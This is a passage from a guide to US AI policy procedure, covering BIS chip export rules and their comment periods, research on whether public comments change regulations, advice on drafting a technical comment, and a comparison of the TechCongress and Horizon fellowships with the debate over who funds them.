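| Effect while comments were open | None | In effect from 13 January; companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May |
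| Outcome | No final rule | Never enforced; BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 |

BIS took comments on the diffusion rule although it didn't have to. The official record, BIS (2025), lists only 67 comments on the docket, though the rule would have set licensing terms for AI chips worldwide. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

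An agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO answered in May that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they could not rule out later penalties, because the government has five years to bring a case.

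BIS had nearly issued a replacement by then. It sent OIRA a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had already stated in the Unified Agenda that it planned to rescind parts of the diffusion rule and write a simpler one. People who checked OIRA's list in February knew that a rule was coming, but not what was in it.

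BIS finally rescinded most of the diffusion rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), another interim final rule, which took effect when published on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows that the center will give remote access to a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Previously, US controls generally did not stop data centers from renting out chips remotely to customers who could not have imported them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

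A keyword search for "artificial intelligence" may miss much of this rule because BIS now writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead, under Executive Order 14434. Searching by RIN (0694-AK50) or docket number (BIS-2026-0628) is safer.

### Do comments change rules?

Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, ran one of the first large tests of whether comments change rules. *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (2006) covers about 1,400 comments on 40 rules from four federal agencies. She coded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation than the agency had proposed, then compared each proposal with the final rule. Agencies tended to move in the direction the comments favoured, especially when commenters agreed with one another. However, the rules were mostly obscure, which gave agencies less reason to resist. The study also cannot rule out that the same groups were persuading officials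 in private.

Businesses and wealthier organisations had more influence than other commenters. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, also from 2006, Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee studied 30 rules and nearly 1,700 comments. Businesses sent more than half of the comments, and agencies shifted toward what businesses wanted but not detectably toward what others wanted. In *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, Carpenter, Judge-Lord and colleagues later examined more than 260,000 comments on financial rules. Wealthier organisations commented more often and won more changes, and part of their advantage seemed to come from more technically sophisticated comments. This is mildly encouraging for an engineer who has no lobbying budget but can write a technically sophisticated comment.

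Sending the same letter thousands of times is less effective than filing a few detailed comments. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2020) found that the Environmental Protection Agency was less responsive to mass comment campaigns than to other comments. In an extreme case, the Federal Communications Commission received some 22 million comments in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The commission still repealed the rules. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent three issues back to the commission, including the effect on public safety, which local officials had raised in detailed comments.

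None of these studies covers export controls. BIS has no legal duty to answer comments on them, so the effect there could well be smaller.

### Writing a useful comment

A good comment identifies a provision, gives evidence of what would go wrong, and offers replacement text. General support or opposition can go in one sentence. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), on a different BIS chip rule, is a useful model of the format. It gives the RIN and docket number at the top and begins with general points about the rule.

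BIS's 2024 reporting proposal left a gap that a machine learning engineer could have spotted. It defined training to include both pretraining and fine-tuning but did not say whether a company should add the stages together. A comment might have read:

> Proposed § 702.7(a)(1)(i) covers any training run above 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total exceeds the threshold but neither stage does alone, so two developers with identical models could disagree about whether they must report. BIS could add: "Operations from all stages of training the same model count toward the threshold." It should also state whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the original training, since the company may not know how many operations that training used.

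An official could check the arithmetic in a minute and adopt the sentence without changing the policy. The last point also matters because adding the stages together creates a new problem for companies that build on other people's models.

The threshold in the November 2026 rule is open to similar scrutiny. The rule applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to the companies it covers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the number, and the method of adding up linked data centers, as points for industry to comment on. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. At 16-bit precision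 and 40 percent utilization, those chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

Someone who thinks the threshold is too low could start from that calculation. But BIS is also worried about customers running advanced models, which takes far less computing power than training them, so the comment would also need figures for what 760 chips can do with an existing model. Someone who wants the threshold kept or lowered would need the same figures.

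Anyone who works at an AI company or a chip designer should get their employer's permission before using internal numbers, because BIS publishes the comments it receives unless the sender marks them as business confidential, gives a legal reason, starts the file name with "BC" and supplies a public version. It may also be worth sending a copy beyond BIS, since the officials best placed to change the number may work elsewhere. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the press release (BIS, 2026).

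## Where to learn procedure: reading, courses and fellowships

Good introductions to all three procedures are free, and someone who reads for an hour a night can finish them in about a week. Fellowships teach far more, but they take few people and start once a year. TechCongress and Horizon, the two compared here, have both closed applications for 2027, so a newcomer has roughly six months to read and practise before the next round.

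### What to read

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* is a good first read on bills. It takes an hour or two and follows a bill through both chambers, with a lot on how floor procedure differs between the House and Senate.

On appropriations, the same service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process: An Introduction* takes about an hour to read. It covers how Congress sets an overall total, divides it among the subcommittees and handles late bills. Schuman and Dayton's *The Appropriations Playbook* is more practical and worth a full evening, because it explains how to write a funding request and whom to send it to. December is a good month to read it, since congressional offices start collecting requests soon afterwards.

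For rulemaking, the Congressional Research Service has a two-page overview that takes ten minutes to read. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* answers common questions in order, from where an agency gets its authority to what happens after publication, and takes under an hour. The next thing to read is section 553 of the APA, which is about a page long. For anyone interested in chip exports, a recent BIS rule is also useful, because general guides cover rules that skip notice and comment only briefly.

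The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs the Horizon Fellowship, also has a free website called Emerging Tech Policy Careers. It has guides to particular agencies, work in Congress, and internships and fellowships. The guides help more with choosing where to work than with learning procedure, and an hour reading about the institution one hopes to join is enough to begin with.

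### An exercise with public records

After the reading, it helps to trace one bill, one funding line and one rule through the public record. Each takes an afternoon at most. It also helps to note the last date on which an outsider could have changed each text, and whom they would have had to contact.

For the bill, a reader can look up the National AI Initiative Act (H.R. 6216, 116th Congress) on Congress.gov. A version of it became law as part of the defense authorization for fiscal 2021, although the bill's own page makes it look as if it failed. The reader can then compare the two versions. The defense bill's page also records a presidential veto and the votes that overrode it.

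CAISI's money for fiscal 2026 is a useful funding line to trace, because an advocacy group that had lobbied for the money misread the final wording. A reader can start with the sentence about it in the explanatory statement for Public Law 119-74, then work backwards through the House and Senate committee reports to the president's request. At each stage, the reader can note the amount and whether the wording sets a minimum, a maximum or neither.

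For the rule, a reader can use the Treasury Department's restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI companies. Treasury's 2024 proposal offered several possible thresholds for training compute, and Treasury explained its choice when it published the final rule that November. A reader can start with Treasury's question about the thresholds, then read three or four of the comments and Treasury's answer. Anyone who wants to go further can draft a comment on BIS's rule about remote access to chips, which is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

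### TechCongress and Horizon compared

TechCongress is a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices for most of a year. The Horizon Fellowship places people in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Neither requires policy experience. The 2027 terms come from TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, a job listing from TechCongress (2026), and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints Horizon's announcement.

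| | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | US citizens and people eligible for DACA | People eligible to work in the US |
| Experience | Early-career: 2–6 years. Senior: 8 or more. Seven years falls in between | Junior: usually under 3 years and no PhD. Fellow: 3 or more, or a PhD. Senior: 12 or more |
| Annual rate of pay | $78,000 early-career; $100,600 senior | $78,000 junior; $130,000 fellow; $190,000 or more senior |
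| Length | January to October 2027; senior fellows to December | 6 months for juniors, 12 for others; a second term is possible |
| Training | Three weeks in Washington at the start | Ten weeks, remote and part-time, before the placement |
| Placements | Congress | Congress, executive branch or think tank; juniors only at think tanks |
| Applications for 2027 | Closed in late June 2026 | Closed 30 August 2026 |

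Except at the junior level, Horizon pays much more than TechCongress, even to people with new doctorates. TechCongress counts graduate study as experience, so someone who has just finished a five-year PhD is early-career and earns $65,000 over ten months, equivalent to $78,000 a year. Horizon would normally take the same person as a fellow, at $130,000 for the year plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. TechCongress raised its pay for 2027, having offered the 2026 cohort annual rates of $73,500 and $96,750.

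TechCongress plans to open applications for its January 2028 fellowship in summer 2027. Its job listing gave the last deadline as 25 June, but its *Upskilling Government with Tech Talent* gave 28 June. The earlier date is safer to plan around. Horizon's last two deadlines fell at the end of August.

The procedures a fellow learns depend largely on the placement. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 fellows, including one working on export controls for the House Foreign Affairs majority and one working on AI for Senator Rounds. Only one went to an appropriations committee, and that fellow's job is to improve how the committee tracks its proceedings, not to help decide funding. Horizon's executive branch track is an option for someone who wants to learn rulemaking inside an agency. It has placed people at the Commerce Department, although a post there may not involve writing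 rules.

Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) gives a narrower figure, with 35 alumni hired as congressional staff out of more than 130 fellows. TechCongress also estimates that a third of its fellows stay in government, a third join think tanks or civil society groups, and a third take policy-oriented jobs in industry. Its share could therefore be just as high as Horizon's if counted the same way.

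### What the training covers

Sixteen TechCongress fellows began orientation in January 2026. According to TechCongress (2026), they started the first week by mapping the groups that deal with Congress. They then had sessions on the structure of Congress, committees and their jurisdictions, and how a bill becomes a law. The week ended with a panel of former fellows.

In the second week, two former fellows presented efforts they had supported, one on algorithmic accountability and one on national data privacy. The new fellows studied sample memos, learned what different kinds of congressional letters are for, and practised planning a hearing. They also learned how the cultures of personal offices and committees differ, and visited the Congressional Research Service. On the last day, alumni described a staff member's daily duties and how oversight hearings work.

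In the last few days of orientation, fellows learned how to research offices that might want their skills. They then met congressional staff at a launch event on 29 January. TechCongress also lists workshops on House and Senate floor procedure and on investigations, as well as visits to universities, civil society groups and technology companies.

Neither description of the TechCongress orientation lists a session on appropriations or agency rulemaking. Fellows may learn about these later, but it would be sensible to read about both before arriving. The application requires a technology policy memo, so candidates have to learn the format before TechCongress teaches it.

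Horizon trains its fellows before they have a placement. According to Rutgers, the ten-week training is remote and part-time, so students and people with jobs can take part. In 2027 it runs from January to March and covers the mechanics of the federal government, memo writing and policy analysis. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet dozens of people working in technology policy. In April and May, fellows apply to host organisations while Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. Horizon says nearly all of them find a host.

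People who cannot leave a job for a year have other options. Horizon's Career Accelerator is virtual and runs from September 2026 to May 2027, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). It starts with four to six weeks of optional modules that take a few hours a week, and participants can also submit a funding proposal. Horizon also runs a workshop in August. People who already have policy experience can apply to its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places them in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

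Congressional internships usually last a summer or a semester and suit students best. Interns answer phones and sort mail, but they also attend hearings and see how an office decides what to work on. TechCongress does not count internships toward its two-year minimum.

### Does studying beforehand help?

Nobody has properly tested this. The most useful evidence is Shorr's (2018) evaluation of TechCongress's first three cohorts, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, based on interviews with ten fellows and seven of the senior staff who had supervised them. Seven fellows had used letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had staffed hearings, and five had used meetings with outside visitors, but only two had worked on bills. Five of the ten were still serving when Shorr interviewed them, and those interviews began in their third month, so some may have worked on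 bills later.

A newcomer who studies only how a bill becomes law may be poorly prepared for a fellow's work. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get legislation passed. They are more likely to need to know what existing law requires of an agency and which committee can question it. One fellow in the evaluation noticed within a month of arriving that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as a statute required.

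One supervisor urged fellows to do "anything you can do to prepare in advance or within that first month", so that they would learn how the Senate and a congressional office work, and what is practical, and could get to policy sooner. But a fellow who was taking his own meetings after a couple of months said that "ninety-five per cent of the learning is just showing up". Nobody in his office had set out to teach him. He took on tasks from busy colleagues, and at first he probably made more work for them than he saved.

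These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A newcomer can read about Senate procedure but has to watch an office to learn what it considers practical, and the fellow was mostly describing what he learned about the office. Preparation might have left his colleagues with fewer early mistakes to correct, but he did not say what those mistakes were.

Shorr did not compare fellows who had prepared with those who had not, and everything in the evaluation is self-reported. The 95 percent figure was one person's impression. TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, helped shape the questions, and Shorr acknowledged that the project was not designed to look for weaknesses.

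Moore, a former House staff member, estimates that a fellow who produces one unit of work in the first year can produce three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. Taken literally, this means the first year contributes one fortieth of the four-year total. The estimate appears in *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a profile by Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation that funds TechCongress. Moore did not explain how he measured output, and people who stay for four years were probably better at the job to begin with.

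If he is even roughly right, a second year in Congress is worth more than any amount of reading, but most fellows do not get one. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) quoted Moore as saying that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. The others have less time to make up for a slow start. In 2026, orientation filled most of January and placement interviews ran through February and March, so an early-career fellow could have had as little as seven months in an office.

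Reading cannot teach procedures that Congress has not written down. Julie Lin, a former Microsoft hardware engineer, became a TechCongress fellow in 2022 with a high-school knowledge of government. She told TechCongress in an interview that she was shocked to find no onboarding plans and few written processes in Congress. People passed on what they knew by word of mouth. Even from inside, she often could not tell why a bill had suddenly gained momentum. She and another former fellow are now building a tool to map the influences on legislation.

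Lin is one former fellow, and the organisation that placed her conducted the interview. Her account still gives good reason to learn the formal rules first, since they are among the few things about Congress that are written down and her colleagues had little time to teach.

### Who pays for the fellows

TechCongress and Horizon pay their fellows, so a congressional office gets an extra adviser for free. Critics worry about what the donors get in return. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported on Horizon's main backer, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which was funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, some of whom were advising senators who led on AI legislation. It had also given OpenAI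 $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have a stake. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried more about the funder's beliefs than its investments. She thought a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

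Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the fellowship has no particular policy goals. He said it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. However, Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even so, the document makes Zwetsloot's reply less convincing for the earliest fellows than for later ones.

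Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage funds for other donors, so an outsider usually cannot tell from the filings whose money it was. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, has called for full disclosure of fellows' backing, which these filings do not provide.

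Technology companies have also paid for fellows more directly. Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 percent of the money for six AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association said the companies had no say in who the fellows were or where they worked.

TechCongress began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Moore told Bordelon that it had since stopped taking corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. He also argued that fellows who understand technology are better at resisting lobbyists. The 2018 evaluation partly supports this claim, since both fellows and supervisors valued the fellows' ability to challenge visitors' technical claims.

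Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but did not identify any provision they had changed to suit a funder. Raji's concern is harder to check, because donors can affect which problems an office's staff notice just by paying for people with a particular expertise, even if they ask for nothing.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, considers the fellowships broadly positive but thinks Congress should not need them. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, he asked why it relies on the private sector "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself?" He had earlier told Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress does not build lasting expertise.

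The people who run the fellowships largely agree with him. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), Moore said that technical expertise "needs to live in-house", and Zwetsloot has said he hopes programmes like his will become unnecessary. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until the 1990s, which cost $22 million a year by the end. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology policy group, estimates that an equivalent would now cost about $100 million. That is a tiny share of the federal budget, but Kosar points out that voters often think Congress already has too many staff.

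Applicants should ask each programme who funds it and how it handles conflicts of interest. Applicants may also have conflicts of their own. TechCongress requires fellows to sign a statement that they have none, and it counts a partner's financial interests as well as the fellow's. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company should tell the programme before accepting a place.
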